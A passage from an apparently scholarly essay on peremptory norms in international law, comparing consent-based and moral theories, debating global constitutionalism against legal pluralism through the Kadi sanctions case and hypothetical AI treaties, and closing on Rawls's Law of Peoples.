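In his 1983 article *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?*, the French jurist Prosper Weil raised a more political worry, that if the "international community" can make rules that bind dissenters, a few influential states will claim to speak for it and impose their own values in the name of law. The Commission partly answers this by insisting on a "representative" majority, which stops a single bloc from passing itself off as the community. But in practice, judges and legal experts usually decide whether a majority is representative. Even a genuine majority consists of governments,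 many of which their own people did not choose, so their acceptance may establish that a norm is legally valid without showing much about its legitimacy.

### The General Assembly's response

Governments had a chance to respond to the experts in 2022, when the Commission asked the General Assembly to annex the conclusions to a resolution and commend them to states. The Assembly could not agree and postponed the matter for a year. According to Tladi, a compromise text was set to pass unless a delegation objected by a deadline, and China, Morocco, Cameroon and Russia objected. China, Morocco and Cameroon did so because of the annexed list of norms, and the dispute centred on self-determination. South Africa and Sierra Leone then objected too, but only to protect a stronger text.

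Tladi points out that all four governments face accusations of violating norms on the list, and that four governments cannot undo the acceptance of the rest. He is right that four are too few, but he was defending his own project, and his account relies on closed consultations that outsiders cannot check. The other governments' silence is also weak evidence of acceptance, because a state can "take note" of a list without accepting that every norm on it is peremptory.

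The 2023 resolution took note of the International Law Commission's conclusions but did not annex or commend them. The difference between noting and commending is political rather than legal. The resolution also took note of "the range of comments and observations" that governments had made. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Sixth Committee* (2023) lists China, Morocco and Cameroon among the states that explained their positions after allowing the text to pass.

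The resolution did not schedule further debate on the subject. The International Law Commission's online summary of the topic, last updated in March 2026, lists no later action by the Assembly, but it also omits the 2023 resolution, so it is poor evidence that the Assembly took none.

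## The view that peremptory norms bind because of what they protect

Decades before states wrote Article 53, jurists argued that some treaties are void because of their content. On this view, a treaty to enslave people is void because of what slavery does to its victims, and acceptance by states can only confirm that the treaty is void. If the view is right, it explains why a peremptory norm binds a state that rejects it, which the acceptance view could not explain.

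### Verdross on forbidden treaties

The Austrian jurist Alfred Verdross made the classic case for this view in his 1937 article "Forbidden Treaties in International Law". He began with national law, where courts refuse to enforce immoral contracts, including those that restrict one party's freedom excessively or degradingly. Developed legal systems share this rule, so Verdross considered it a general principle of law, and such principles were already a source of international law. He concluded that immoral treaties were also void.

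Verdross decided which treaties are immoral by asking what every state has to do for its people. He named four tasks: keeping order at home, defending the country, caring for people's bodily and spiritual welfare, and protecting citizens abroad. He considered a treaty void if it stopped a state from performing any of them. For example, a state could not validly promise to cut its police and courts until they could no longer protect life and property, or to close its hospitals and schools.

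Verdross still relied partly on agreement, since he was looking for an "ethical minimum" that all states recognize. But in his view a state did not have to consent to each prohibition separately, because the prohibitions followed from tasks it already had.

According to the legal scholar Felix Lange, Verdross and other German-speaking jurists developed the concept in the 1920s and 1930s to attack the Paris Peace Treaties, which Germany was trying ever more aggressively to revise. Those treaties had limited the German and Austrian armies, and one of Verdross's examples was a treaty that left a state defenceless. This history does not refute his argument, but defence is the weakest of his four tasks, because a state may protect its people better by disarming together with its neighbours than by arming against them.

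Verdross later joined the International Law Commission and worked on the law of treaties there. Karliuha (2024), in *Human Dignity as the Foundation of Peremptory Norms in International Law*, quotes him telling the Commission that peremptory norms concern the interests "of all mankind". By then he was putting less weight on what a state needs to function and more on the interests of people everywhere.

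### The state as a trustee

The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent developed the most detailed modern theory of this kind. They treat the state as a fiduciary, someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit, as a trustee or guardian does. Their argument, which they summarized for an online debate (Criddle and Fox-Decent 2009, *YJIL Symposium*), runs roughly as follows.

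1. A fiduciary relationship exists when one party holds discretionary power over another's interests, for the other's sake, and the other cannot exercise that power herself.
2. The law can authorize such power only if the holder may not exploit it, because the person subject to it has dignity and rights of her own.
3. States hold power of this kind. They legislate, judge and enforce, and private individuals are not entitled to do so.
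4. A state therefore has authority only to act on behalf of the people subject to its power, and it must treat each of them as an equal.
5. No state can enslave or torture someone on that person's behalf.
6. A state therefore has no authority to do these things, and it cannot get that authority from a treaty partner that does not have it either.

The idea that such duties need no consent comes from Immanuel Kant's account of parenthood. Parents create a child without asking it, and the child cannot survive alone, so they owe it care whether or not they promised any. In the same way, a state owes duties to people because it has power over them. On this view, peremptory norms are conditions of sovereignty rather than exceptions to it. In *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights*, Fox-Decent and Criddle (2009) say these duties rule out instrumentalization, which is treating a person merely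 as a tool, and domination, which is subjecting her to someone else's arbitrary will.

The theory uses parenthood only to show that a duty can arise without consent. The comparison does not imply that governments may treat adults as children, so it does not conflict with Kant's own view that a paternal government was the worst despotism imaginable.

It is harder to show that a state's lack of authority makes a treaty void. Limits on a government's authority usually have no effect in international law. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, for instance, a state can rarely escape a treaty by showing that its officials exceeded their powers under national law. Criddle and Fox-Decent therefore have to establish that the fiduciary limit is part of international law itself. They argue that it is, because international law gives states their authority on fiduciary terms. This is coherent, but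 no treaty sets out those terms, so the argument depends on their interpretation of the legal system as a whole.

### Which norms the theory yields

Criddle and Fox-Decent give criteria for deciding which norms are peremptory. A norm must have the qualities that the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller expected of any law, such as being public, clear, stable and not retroactive. It must also serve the people rather than their officials, treat people even-handedly and respect their legitimate interests. Most human rights pass these tests, but the only peremptory norms are those that are also indispensable either to everyone's basic and equal security or to the rule of law.

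The ban on genocide qualifies because genocide destroys the people for whom the state holds its power. The ban on slavery qualifies because the state must regard everyone under its power as capable of having rights, and slavery denies that capacity. The theory also yields bans on torture, murder, forced disappearance, prolonged arbitrary detention, systematic racial discrimination and the use of force contrary to the UN Charter. Criddle and Fox-Decent add a ban on public corruption, arguing that a nation's wealth belongs equally to all its people. They leave out the ban on piracy because pirates act for private ends and the theory limits only states.

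### What the Commission conceded about values

The best official support for the moral view is the International Law Commission's conclusion 2, which says that peremptory norms reflect and protect the fundamental values of the international community. The commentary cites a good deal of authority for this, including the ICJ's 1951 statement that genocide "shocks the conscience of mankind" and is contrary to moral law. In 1998 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia linked the rank of the ban on torture to the importance of the values it protects. Germany, Mexico and Portugal have made similar statements in the General Assembly's legal committee.

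The Commission's earlier work had arguably gone further. Karliuha points out that the Commission said in 1966 that a rule may be peremptory because of its subject matter rather than its form. Gerald Fitzmaurice, who drafted reports on the law of treaties for the Commission, wrote in 1958 that such rules involve "considerations of morals and of international good order".

But in 2022 the Commission conceded only a limited role to values. Its commentary says that they provide "in part" a rationale for a norm's peremptory status, and that evidence about them may support a finding that the norm is peremptory. That evidence is neither sufficient nor required. The Commission attributes the norms' universal application and higher rank to the ban on contracting out, not to the values.

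In *Peremptory Norms and Fundamental Values* (2022), the legal scholar Adil Haque argues that the moral function of peremptory norms best explains their content, characteristics and legal consequences. He treats the ban on states contracting out of these norms as a result of that function, not as the norms' foundation.

The consequences in the Commission's own conclusions support him. A ban on contracting out limits what states can do by agreement, but it does not explain why no emergency can excuse a breach, or why other states must refuse to recognize a situation that a serious breach has created. One can imagine a procedural rule that no treaty may alter but that a state may break in an emergency. The consequences make much more sense together if the norm is meant to protect people from something like genocide.

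Haque does not reject acceptance, however. He presents his argument as a way of being "better positivists". Positivists hold that what counts as law depends on social facts, such as what states have accepted, and not on moral merit. On his account, humans created peremptory norms for a moral purpose. That purpose may explain every feature of the norm without showing that the norm would bind if states had never adopted it.

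### Buchanan on the worth of a state's consent

The philosopher Allen Buchanan starts with the government that consents. In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), he argues that a government is morally justified in wielding political power only if it does a credible job of protecting at least the most basic human rights of everyone it governs, and respects those rights itself as it does so. A government that massacres a minority fails this condition, even if other governments recognize it and its ambassadors sit at the UN.

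A government's signature on a treaty can give its people a moral reason to comply only if the government is entitled to act for them. Many governments are not, and weak states often agree to treaties because the consequences of refusing would be too severe. Buchanan concludes that, in the world as it is now, the consent of states cannot make international law legitimate.

That conclusion is persuasive, but it concerns legitimacy rather than validity. If every treaty signed by an abusive government were void, the world would lose arms-control agreements with dictatorships and the rules that protect prisoners those dictatorships hold. Existing law avoids this by treating such governments as able to bind their states. Buchanan's condition also applies to governments, not to the content of treaties. A government that respects rights at home could still sign a treaty to hand over refugees for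 torture. To explain what is wrong with that treaty, one has to say that even a legitimate government has no authority over some matters.

### Rights that a government cannot waive

Verdross, Buchanan and the fiduciary theorists can all support that claim with the same argument. Haque's account is consistent with the argument but does not depend on it. Only the person to whom a duty is owed, or someone acting with her authority, can release others from it. Two governments that owe each other low tariffs can agree to raise them. But a government's duty not to torture a prisoner is owed to the prisoner. Another government cannot release it from that duty, even if the prisoner is that other government's citizen, because he has not authorized anyone to have him tortured. An agreement among 190 governments cannot release it either, since they have no more right to give up his protection than two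 governments do.

States have already written something like this into ordinary treaty law. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 allow the parties to make special agreements, but no such agreement may restrict the rights the conventions give wounded soldiers, prisoners of war and civilians.

The argument also fills the gap in the acceptance view. A state that objects to the ban on torture is still bound because it never had the right to withhold the protection, so neither its consent nor its dissent matters. Defenders of this view therefore don't have to explain how a majority of governments acquired power over the rest.

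By itself, though, the argument shows only that the moral duty survives the treaty. The law could void the treaty, or leave it in force and hold both governments responsible for what they do under it. Voiding it is the better response when the treaty's only purpose is to authorize the wrong, but that is a further judgment about how the law should work.

The argument also applies to many rights that are not peremptory. Suppose two governments agree that each may use AI systems to read the private messages of the other's citizens. The citizens' privacy does not belong to their governments either, yet privacy is not on the Commission's list, and every state limits it. The fiduciary theory offers a way to distinguish peremptory rights from others. A government can sometimes justify a limit on privacy to the person affected, for example when a judge authorizes a search for evidence of a murder.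 It could not justify torture to the victim as something done on his behalf. This distinction is sound in principle, but its application to mass surveillance is open to much dispute, because governments also defend such surveillance as protection for the people they watch.

### More norms than states recognize

Corruption shows how far moral theories can depart from the law. Suppose two presidents conclude a treaty in which each promises to shelter the money the other steals. Under the fiduciary theory, the treaty is presumably void. But the Commission's list has no norm against corruption, and it would be hard to show that states as a whole regard such a norm as peremptory. The test of what is "indispensable" to the rule of law might also cover independent courts or a free press.

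An appeal to dignity alone is even broader. Karliuha argues that human dignity underlies all peremptory norms, and notes that the treaties against slavery, apartheid and torture refer to it in their preambles. But the preamble to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights derives all of the Covenant's rights from dignity, including those that states may suspend in an emergency. Dignity may well be part of the reason for every peremptory norm, but it is not enough to distinguish these norms from other human rights.

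Defenders can reply that what states recognize is a poor standard for judging a moral theory, since a theory that agreed with states in 1825 would have been wrong about slavery. That year the US Supreme Court decided *The Antelope*, a case about a captured ship carrying some 280 enslaved Africans. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the slave trade was contrary to the law of nature, but held that it did not violate international law because nations had long practised it and some still did. The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin discusses the case in *In Praise of Jus Cogens' Conceptual Incoherence* (2018).

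This reply defends the moral judgment, but it raises a problem about dates. If slavery treaties were void because of what slavery does to people, they were already void in 1825. Yet Article 64 allows peremptory norms to emerge over time, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights treated the norm against slavery as one that had emerged this way in its Saramaka judgment. Fox-Decent and Criddle deny that human rights are timeless natural rights, because they think these rights arise from the state's power over people. But states had that power in 1825 too. It seems better to say that the moral reason for the norm already existed, and that a treaty became legally void on this ground only once states accepted the norm. Moral theories may then justify more norms than the law contains without being mistaken about morality or the law.

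### Aggression and self-determination

Alexander Orakhelashvili (2009), responding to Criddle and Fox-Decent in *YJIL Symposium*, objects that the fiduciary theory explains why human rights, humanitarian law and self-determination bind states, but not why the ban on the use of force against other states is peremptory. The theory is about how a state treats the people under its power, whereas aggression is primarily a wrong by one state against another. On his view, some peremptory norms protect the existence and survival of states themselves.

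Criddle and Fox-Decent hold that unlawful force also denies people secure and equal freedom. This is plainly true of most wars, but less convincing for an almost bloodless annexation after which the new rulers govern better than the old ones. In their later book *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, as Ohlin describes it, Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that states also hold their power in trust for humanity at large, and so owe duties to other states and to foreigners. This extends the theory to aggression but weakens it, because although an invader has power over the people it conquers, humanity as a whole is not subject to any one state in the way that a child is subject to its parents.

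The argument about waiver does better here. If two states agree to attack a third, they are trying to waive rights that belong to the third state and its people. A harder case is a government that agrees in advance to let a neighbour invade whenever it likes. States can invite foreign troops, so the government's consent must matter. The treaty is objectionable because it gives away the people's control over their own future, so the objection rests mainly on self-determination.

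Self-determination raises a separate difficulty, which Orakhelashvili does not address. Colonial powers also claimed to be trustees. The League of Nations Covenant of 1919 placed former German and Ottoman territories under foreign administration as "a sacred trust of civilisation". If a state's only duty were to govern in its subjects' interests, a colonial power that ruled well would do nothing wrong. Criddle and Fox-Decent can answer that colonial rule is still domination, because the colonized do not control the power that rules them, however kindly it treats them. That answer is right, but it relies much more on non-domination than on trusteeship. Criddle and Fox-Decent also have to explain why the right to self-determination belongs to a people as a group, when their theory starts from individuals.

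### Who decides what morality requires

If moral reasoning could void a treaty directly, each government would be tempted to do the reasoning itself. Verdross's article shows the danger, because a principle about what states owe their people was also useful to governments that wanted to rearm. Orakhelashvili welcomes the fiduciary theory as an explanation of many peremptory norms but rejects its authors' criticism of Article 53. He thinks no theory should displace a test that expresses the will of the international community.

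Criddle and Fox-Decent answer that their theory supplies definite criteria and depends on a legal relationship, unlike older appeals to natural law, the idea that reason and morality determine at least part of what the law is. Ohlin is sympathetic to the theory but still regards it as natural law, because its criteria come from reasoning about sovereignty and not from treaties or custom. He is right, since two governments could accept all the criteria and still disagree about whether the rule of law requires a free press, and no document would settle the matter.

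Ohlin adds that no account of peremptory norms has clear criteria, and that the confusion did some good. Lawyers who would have rejected an open appeal to natural law accepted a Latin term that left the question unanswered, and he credits this "noble lie" with making modern human rights law possible. The suggestion is interesting but very hard to test, because we can't observe how the law would have developed if lawyers had been more open.

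The best reply to the worry about who decides is to separate the role of moral argument from that of acceptance by states. Moral argument explains why certain norms should bind everyone, including states that object, and gives governments a reason to accept them. Acceptance by states then determines which norms a court may use to void a treaty. The Commission's conclusion 2 is compatible with this division, though the Commission did not commit itself to it.

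The division would no longer hold if states as a whole accepted a new norm that permitted torture. Ohlin argues that peremptory norms cannot be a kind of custom, because states could not free themselves of the ban on genocide by violating it often enough. Violations would indeed not free them, but Article 53 allows states to replace a peremptory norm by accepting a new one of the same rank. Torture could therefore become lawful on the acceptance view if enough states agreed, while on the moral view no majority would be large enough, because its governments would still be giving away protection that belongs to their victims. Article 53 favours the acceptance view on legal validity, but the new norm would have no legitimacy, and a government would be right to refuse to follow it.

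## Global constitutionalism and legal pluralism

Lawyers disagree about whether individual norms bind because states accept them or because of their moral purpose, and also about the kind of legal system those norms belong to. Global constitutionalism is the view that international law has, or is acquiring, higher rules that limit states as a constitution limits a government. Legal pluralism is the view that several legal orders, such as UN law, EU law and the law of each state, coexist with no agreed rule that ranks them.

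The dispute matters most for agreements that conflict with no peremptory norm. If governments agreed on AI rules that breached a regional bill of rights, a constitutionalist would look for a higher rule to settle the conflict, while a pluralist would expect each legal order to give its own answer.

### What constitutionalists add to the rule on void treaties

Article 53 only invalidates treaties. To explain how states can acquire duties they never accepted, Christian Tomuschat, a German international lawyer and former member of the International Law Commission, argued that sovereignty is itself a legal status in lectures published in 1993 as *Obligations Arising for States Without or Against Their Will*. A new state gets its independence, its equality with other states and its power to make treaties from rules that existed before it did. Those rules also impose duties, which a state cannot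 decline while keeping the status. Tomuschat regarded this small body of basic rules as the constitution of international society.

The argument is strong for rules that sovereignty depends on, such as the duty to respect other states' independence. It is weaker for human rights, because a government could enjoy every advantage of sovereignty even if international law ignored how it treated its own people. To justify human rights duties, Tomuschat must also appeal to values that states share, which reopens the dispute about acceptance and morality.

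Bardo Fassbender, another German scholar, argued in a 1998 article that the UN Charter is the constitution of the international community because it has features that ordinary treaties lack. It set up organs that can bind members. Article 103 puts it above other treaties, and Article 2(6) extends its principles to non-members as far as peace and security require. An amendment takes effect for every member once two thirds of them ratify it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, so it can bind a state that voted against it.

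Fassbender's reading adds a way to rank agreements that are all valid. A treaty that conflicts with the Charter remains valid, but its conflicting terms normally give way. The reading's weakness is that the Charter has no bill of rights and no court that every member must obey, and any of five states can veto the decisions of its most powerful organ.

Erika de Wet bases her account of an international constitution on shared values. In a 2006 article she described an emerging "international value system" of norms with strong ethical content and special legal standing. Some have that standing because they are peremptory, others because they create obligations *erga omnes*. Regional systems such as the European Convention on Human Rights develop the same values further. On this account, peremptory norms are the core of a larger body of law that courts at every level can help to enforce. A court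 could therefore use those values to interpret an AI treaty even if none of the treaty's provisions were void.

In a course at the European University Institute, De Wet also suggested testing her thesis by examining whether the value system's hierarchy of rights survives a conflict with binding Security Council resolutions. The result would help show how far the system has developed. For this topic she assigned *Kadi*, a case about a man whose assets the Council had ordered states to freeze.

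Anne Peters (2009) goes furthest. She argues that the "ultimate normative source" of international law is humanity rather than sovereignty, and that the law exists for the sake of individuals. In the long run, she thinks, individuals should have some limited power to make it. Sovereignty must then be justified by what it does for people, much as in the fiduciary theory. To show that an AI-values agreement was legitimate, its defenders would have to justify it to the people who will live with the systems and explain what part those people had in making it, even if the agreement broke no peremptory norm.

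The legal scholar Nico Krisch is a leading critic of constitutionalism, but his *The case for pluralism in postnational law* (2022) explains its appeal fairly. State consent has lost much of its power to justify international rules, because governments now delegate decisions to international bodies and rely heavily on soft law. A global constitution is meant to replace institutions that arose by accident or to suit the powerful with ones that people could defend by argument. The political theorist David Held proposed that everyone affected by an issue should have a right to take part in deciding it, with powers divided between levels of government as in a federation. Disputes over those powers would be hard to settle, but Held preferred to decide them publicly and on principle rather than leave them to dominant states and markets.

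Krisch first criticizes most global constitutionalists for drawing on only part of the domestic tradition. In that part, as in nineteenth-century Germany, a constitution limits a ruler who already has power. The American and French revolutions produced a more ambitious idea, in which a people creates all public power and sets its terms. Constitutions today get most of their prestige from the revolutionary idea, but most global proposals offer only limits on power. The criticism is fair against anyone who thinks that calling the Charter a constitution makes it democratic. But the rule that voids a treaty to commit genocide is valuable whether or not a world people enacted it, so the criticism does not show that limits on power are worthless.

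### Why pluralists distrust a single hierarchy

Krisch's main objection is that powerful states, rather than philosophers, would write the global constitution, and that it would mostly follow the interests of those who can get the rest to agree. He developed this objection in his 2010 book *Beyond Constitutionalism* and defended it in a 2012 online reply of the same title to a reviewer, Tom de Boer. His example is the Security Council veto. De Boer had called the veto a mistake, but Krisch answers that better design could not have avoided it, because the strongest states of 1945 wanted it. He acknowledges that Fassbender's reading of the Charter gives critics of the veto an argument, but he thinks that calling the Charter a constitution would do much more to legitimate the inequality than to remove it.

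National experience gives some support to this worry. Krisch cites Ran Hirschl, who compared countries that had recently adopted constitutional rights and judicial review and concluded that political elites had used these reforms to protect their position from challenge. One would expect more of this among states, where differences in power are greater and shared institutions are weaker.

Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish international lawyer, argues in his work on international law and hegemony that anyone who claims to speak for everyone does so from a particular position. Governments in a legal dispute therefore try to present their own preference as the interest of the international community, and the one that succeeds no longer has to defend it as a preference. A clause requiring AI systems to respect "the values of humanity" would invite this contest, since somebody has to decide what those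 values are. Anti-colonial writers make a related criticism based on the history of empire.

Koskenniemi still sees a need for universal claims, because a weak state or a mistreated minority cannot demand anything from the strong without them. But he does not share Krisch's support for pluralism. In 2007 he complained that pluralism "ceases to pose demands on the world", meaning that it describes many legal systems and then leaves them as they are. Krisch accepts that this criticism applies to pluralists who treat global law as a set of specialized systems, such as trade law, each following its own logic regardless of what anyone wants. He thinks it does not apply to his own version, because his is an argument about how institutions ought to relate to one another.

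That argument resembles the case for checks and balances. National institutions can represent their people well but tend to ignore outsiders whom their decisions harm. Global institutions include more of the people affected but are too remote for much public participation. Since every level has a serious claim to decide and a serious defect, Krisch would give none the last word. Each would keep the right to challenge the others, and a decision would settle a matter only when the others stopped resisting it. A constitution regulates such checks inside a state, but the different legal orders would have no common constitution. Politics rather than law would therefore govern their relations, as Daniel Halberstam sums up the position.

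Leaving legal orders unranked could restrain power. A government that controls the top of a single hierarchy can bind everyone below, but without a ranking it has to persuade or pressure each legal order separately, and one refusal can reopen the question. An unranked system is also easier to change. Krisch's contrasting example is the US Senate, where every state has two seats. The founders could defend this when states differed less in population, but the constitution now makes it almost impossible to alter.

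Krisch acknowledges that flexibility helps when social change is for the better but does harm when it is for the worse, in which case rigid rules may be preferable. He also accepts that having several legal orders does not automatically help the weak. He cites Balakrishnan Rajagopal's research on activists in India, who could use several bodies of law but found that a victory under one did not necessarily carry over to another. Krisch argues that the greater the inequality of power behind a proposed constitution, the more likely weaker groups are to do better without it, and he thinks this inequality is large at the global level.

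De Boer objects that national courts could use the same freedom to reject international law on narrow or self-serving grounds. Krisch replies that this is "not implausible", and that no external legal rule would stop them. The danger is real. In 2017 Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that the country need not pay the roughly €1.9 billion that the European Court of Human Rights had awarded to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Krisch's answer to such cases is that many people still want important questions decided nationally, and that respecting their autonomy includes respecting this preference. But it is hard to see how the Yukos ruling protected anyone's autonomy, and a government that ignores its citizens' rights can easily claim to speak for their values.

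Some people sympathetic to pluralism also have doubts. Gregory Shaffer argues that Krisch's model reflects European experience, and that some hierarchy is preferable in some contexts. The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick first defended radical pluralism in the European Union but later moved to a milder version with a common legal framework. Krisch (2011), in *Who is afraid of radical pluralism*, attributes the change mainly to concerns about political stability.

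### The case of Yassin Kadi

The best test of the two views is a case brought by Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman living in Jeddah. From 1999 the Security Council required all states to freeze the assets of the Taliban, and later of people associated with Osama bin Laden. A sanctions committee of the Council's members chose whose assets to freeze. It added Kadi to its list on 19 October 2001, and the EU copied his name into its own regulation the same day. Neither the UN nor the EU had shown him the evidence or heard his side. That December he asked the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, to annul the EU measure for violating his rights to property, to a hearing and to review by a court.

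In *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005), the Court of First Instance rejected Kadi's claim. It reasoned that obligations under the UN Charter prevailed even over the treaties that had founded the European Community (the legal core of the EU at the time). The Community was not a member of the UN, but its member states could not give it more power than they had, so its founding treaty obliged it to carry out what the Charter required. The Community also had no discretion over whose assets to freeze. Testing the regulation against European rights would therefore in effect test the UN Security Council's resolution, which the court held it had no power to do.

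The court made one exception, for peremptory norms. These bind the UN's own organs, so a resolution that violated them, "however improbable that may be", would bind nobody. Applying that standard to Kadi's complaints, the court said that only an arbitrary deprivation of property could conflict with a peremptory norm. It found that the freeze on his funds was not arbitrary, because it was temporary rather than a confiscation, it served the fight against terrorism, the Council reviewed the sanctions periodically, and Kadi could apply for money for food, rent, medicine and legal fees. As for a hearing, the court said he could ask his government to take up his case with the sanctions committee.

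The lower court stretched the category of peremptory norms to cover Kadi's rights to property and a fair hearing, but then read those rights so narrowly that freezing his assets without showing him the evidence did not violate them. On appeal, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the European Commission objected that both rights allow exceptions and so could not be peremptory. Neither right is on the International Law Commission's later list of peremptory norms. Peremptory norms are poorly suited to this kind of case because they cover only wrongs severe enough to justify voiding a treaty, and most ordinary injustice is not that severe.

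The European Court of Justice (2008) set the judgment aside, reasoning from within its own legal order. It called the Community's founding treaty a "basic constitutional charter" and held that no international agreement could override the fundamental rights it protected. The court said it was reviewing only the European regulation. It had no power to review the Security Council's resolution, even for compliance with peremptory norms, and annulling the regulation would not affect the resolution's primacy in international law. If the UN Charter had a rank within European law, it would be above ordinary legislation but below fundamental rights.

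The European Commission had argued that the court should not intervene so long as the UN offered an acceptable review. This resembles a compromise the European Court of Human Rights adopted in *Bosphorus* (2005), under which a court presumes that another system's measures are lawful if that system protects rights to an equivalent standard. The judges found that the UN procedure fell far short of this. The sanctions committee decided by consensus, so any member could block a person's removal from the list. The listed person could not take part or send a lawyer, and the committee did not have to give reasons.

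The court concluded that the EU had "patently" failed to respect Kadi's rights of defence. It accepted that the EU could not warn him before the first freeze, since he might have moved his money, and that security might justify withholding some evidence. But the EU had not given him any of the evidence against him. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, while keeping the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

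The EU sent Kadi a summary of the committee's reasons and listed him again that November. Its courts annulled the new listing too, and the last appeal against the annulment failed in 2013. The Security Council had meanwhile created an ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests for removal from its list, and in 2011 it made her recommendations harder to overrule. The UN removed Kadi in October 2012.

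Constitutionalists and pluralists can each find support in this history. The 2005 judgment ranks the law much as a constitutionalist would, with peremptory norms at the top, the Charter beneath them and regional law below that. Kadi lost, but a constitutionalist can attribute that to the limited content of the higher rules rather than to the hierarchy itself. The 2008 judgment gave rights priority over the Security Council, which is the outcome de Wet's test requires. But the rights were European ones, and the court declined to say whether international law protected Kadi at all, so the judgment is weak evidence for an *international* value system. The Irish legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca, who favours a mild constitutionalism, criticized the judges for this and wanted them to engage with international law directly.

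Pluralism explains the 2008 judgment better than constitutionalism does. Two legal orders gave incompatible answers, neither accepted the other's authority to settle the matter, and the UN improved its procedure under the pressure. The case note *Joined Cases C-402/05P and C-415/05P* (2009) describes the court as making European rights prevail over any international obligation, which is true within European law. But the court also expressly left the Security Council's resolution binding in international law, and this combination makes the case pluralist. The court did treat its own legal order as thoroughly hierarchical, but that is compatible with Krisch's pluralism, which rejects only a hierarchy imposed on all legal orders from outside.

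How far the result generalizes is uncertain. The Security Council had other reasons to reform, including criticism from governments and challenges in national courts. The EU was also unusually well placed to resist, because financial sanctions are much less effective if European banks do not apply them. Pluralism checks power when the objecting legal order has some power of its own, and a small state whose court did the same might have faced only a reprimand.

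### An AI treaty that conflicts with European rights

Suppose 130 states and the EU agree on a treaty requiring every AI system offered to the public to refuse to criticize any religion's doctrines. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, and a ban this broad would almost certainly violate it.

A constitutionalist would want an international court to decide, starting with the highest rules. Freedom of expression is not on the Commission's list, so the treaty is probably not void. Article 103 of the UN Charter does not settle the matter either, because the treaty does not conflict with a Charter obligation that clearly protects religious criticism. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects expression but is an ordinary treaty, and the Vienna Convention usually gives priority to the later of two treaties between the same states. On a strict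 view of the hierarchy, the EU would have to carry out the AI treaty. De Wet could ask judges to read the clause narrowly in the light of human rights, though they could hardly interpret "refuse" as "allow". Peters could say that the treaty lacks legitimacy. There may also be no court to hear these arguments, since an international court normally needs the parties' consent to its jurisdiction.

On the pluralist view, the European Court of Justice would decide for the EU by applying EU rights, and other courts would decide for their own legal orders. An EU institution or member state can ask for the court's opinion before the EU concludes an agreement. If the opinion is adverse, the EU cannot conclude the agreement unless it or the EU's founding treaties are changed. The court used this procedure in 2017 to stop an agreement with Canada on airline passenger data, and the two sides began negotiating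 a new one. An adverse opinion on an agreement about AI values would probably lead to a European exemption or a narrower clause.

If the EU had already joined, the court could annul the decision approving the treaty, as it did in 1998 with an earlier agreement. The treaty's validity would then depend on the legal order. It would have no effect inside the EU but would still bind the EU towards its partners, who could demand performance and perhaps retaliate. The EU would have to renegotiate, withdraw if the treaty allowed it, or accept the consequences of a breach. Companies would probably offer one version of their systems in Europe and another elsewhere.

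For this treaty, pluralism protects people better, at least in Europe. But suppose the treaty requires AI systems that screen job applicants to treat women and men equally, and a court in another region refuses to apply it because it conflicts with regional values. Discrimination against women is not on the Commission's list either, so peremptory norms would not decide the case, and a pluralist has no common legal rule to invoke against the court. A constitutionalist can say that the court must apply the treaty. Which view protects rights better depends on whether the global agreement or the regional order is more protective.

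It therefore makes sense to treat peremptory norms as a minimum that no legal order may displace, and to let regional and national courts require more. This would prevent a regional court from approving racial apartheid in the name of pluralism and leave the European court free to reject the clause on religious criticism, though it would not settle the case about job applicants. Krisch would resist making even this minimum a rule above all legal orders, but he could accept it if each order recognized the norms for itself, as most already do.

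### Constitutional claims when states withdraw

In January 2026 the US government ordered its withdrawal from 66 international organizations and bodies, including the International Law Commission. The Commission's members are individual experts, so a state cannot leave it as it would leave an organization. But the order still shows the most powerful state treating international institutions as optional, which makes it harder to describe them as parts of a constitution.

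When states leave international bodies or break the rules, some constitutionalist claims are weakened more than others. Tomuschat's basic rules never depended on membership, so the United States remains bound by the ban on torture whatever bodies it leaves. Peters makes a claim about what would justify international law, which states cannot refute by behaving badly. De Wet's thesis is more vulnerable, because De Wet claims that a shared value system is actually emerging and that courts and institutions increasingly give effect to it. Fassbender's reading of the Charter is also vulnerable, although no state has permanently left the UN. Indonesia announced its withdrawal in 1965 but resumed its seat the next year.

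The retreat weakens the mutual restraint that Krisch's pluralism relies on, even though pluralism never expected a stable hierarchy. Krisch argues that legal orders restrain one another by contesting each other's decisions, as the EU and the Security Council did over Kadi, and a state that simply leaves no longer contests anything. He also feared that powerful states would use a constitution to lock in their advantages, which is a different problem from a government abandoning institutions where it already has those advantages. His concession about rigid rules applies here. When governments are becoming less willing to listen to one another, a few fixed limits that bind them after they leave matter more than they did when he wrote, and peremptory norms are the part of the constitutionalist programme that already works this way in law.

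## Rawls on urgent human rights as the limit of toleration

Peremptory norms leave most questions to national and regional choice, so the length of the list of fixed limits matters a great deal. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) approached the question of how long it should be through the idea of toleration. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) asked which nonliberal societies a liberal democracy should accept as equals, and made respect for a short list of urgent human rights one of the conditions. The book is about what international law ought to contain, so it bears mainly on whether an agreement is legitimate, and only indirectly on whether it is legally valid.

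### Peoples and the two original positions

Rawls writes about "peoples" instead of states because he denies governments the powers, traditionally granted by international law, to go to war for their own interests and to do as they like with the population inside their borders. A people in his sense also has a moral character. It offers others fair terms and keeps to them even when it could gain by cheating, provided the others do the same.

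Rawls describes five kinds of society. Liberal peoples are reasonably just constitutional democracies. Decent peoples are not liberal, but they are peaceful, respect human rights and consult their members. Outlaw states wage aggressive war or violate human rights. Burdened societies have a history or an economy that makes good government very hard. Benevolent absolutisms respect human rights but give their members no meaningful part in political decisions.

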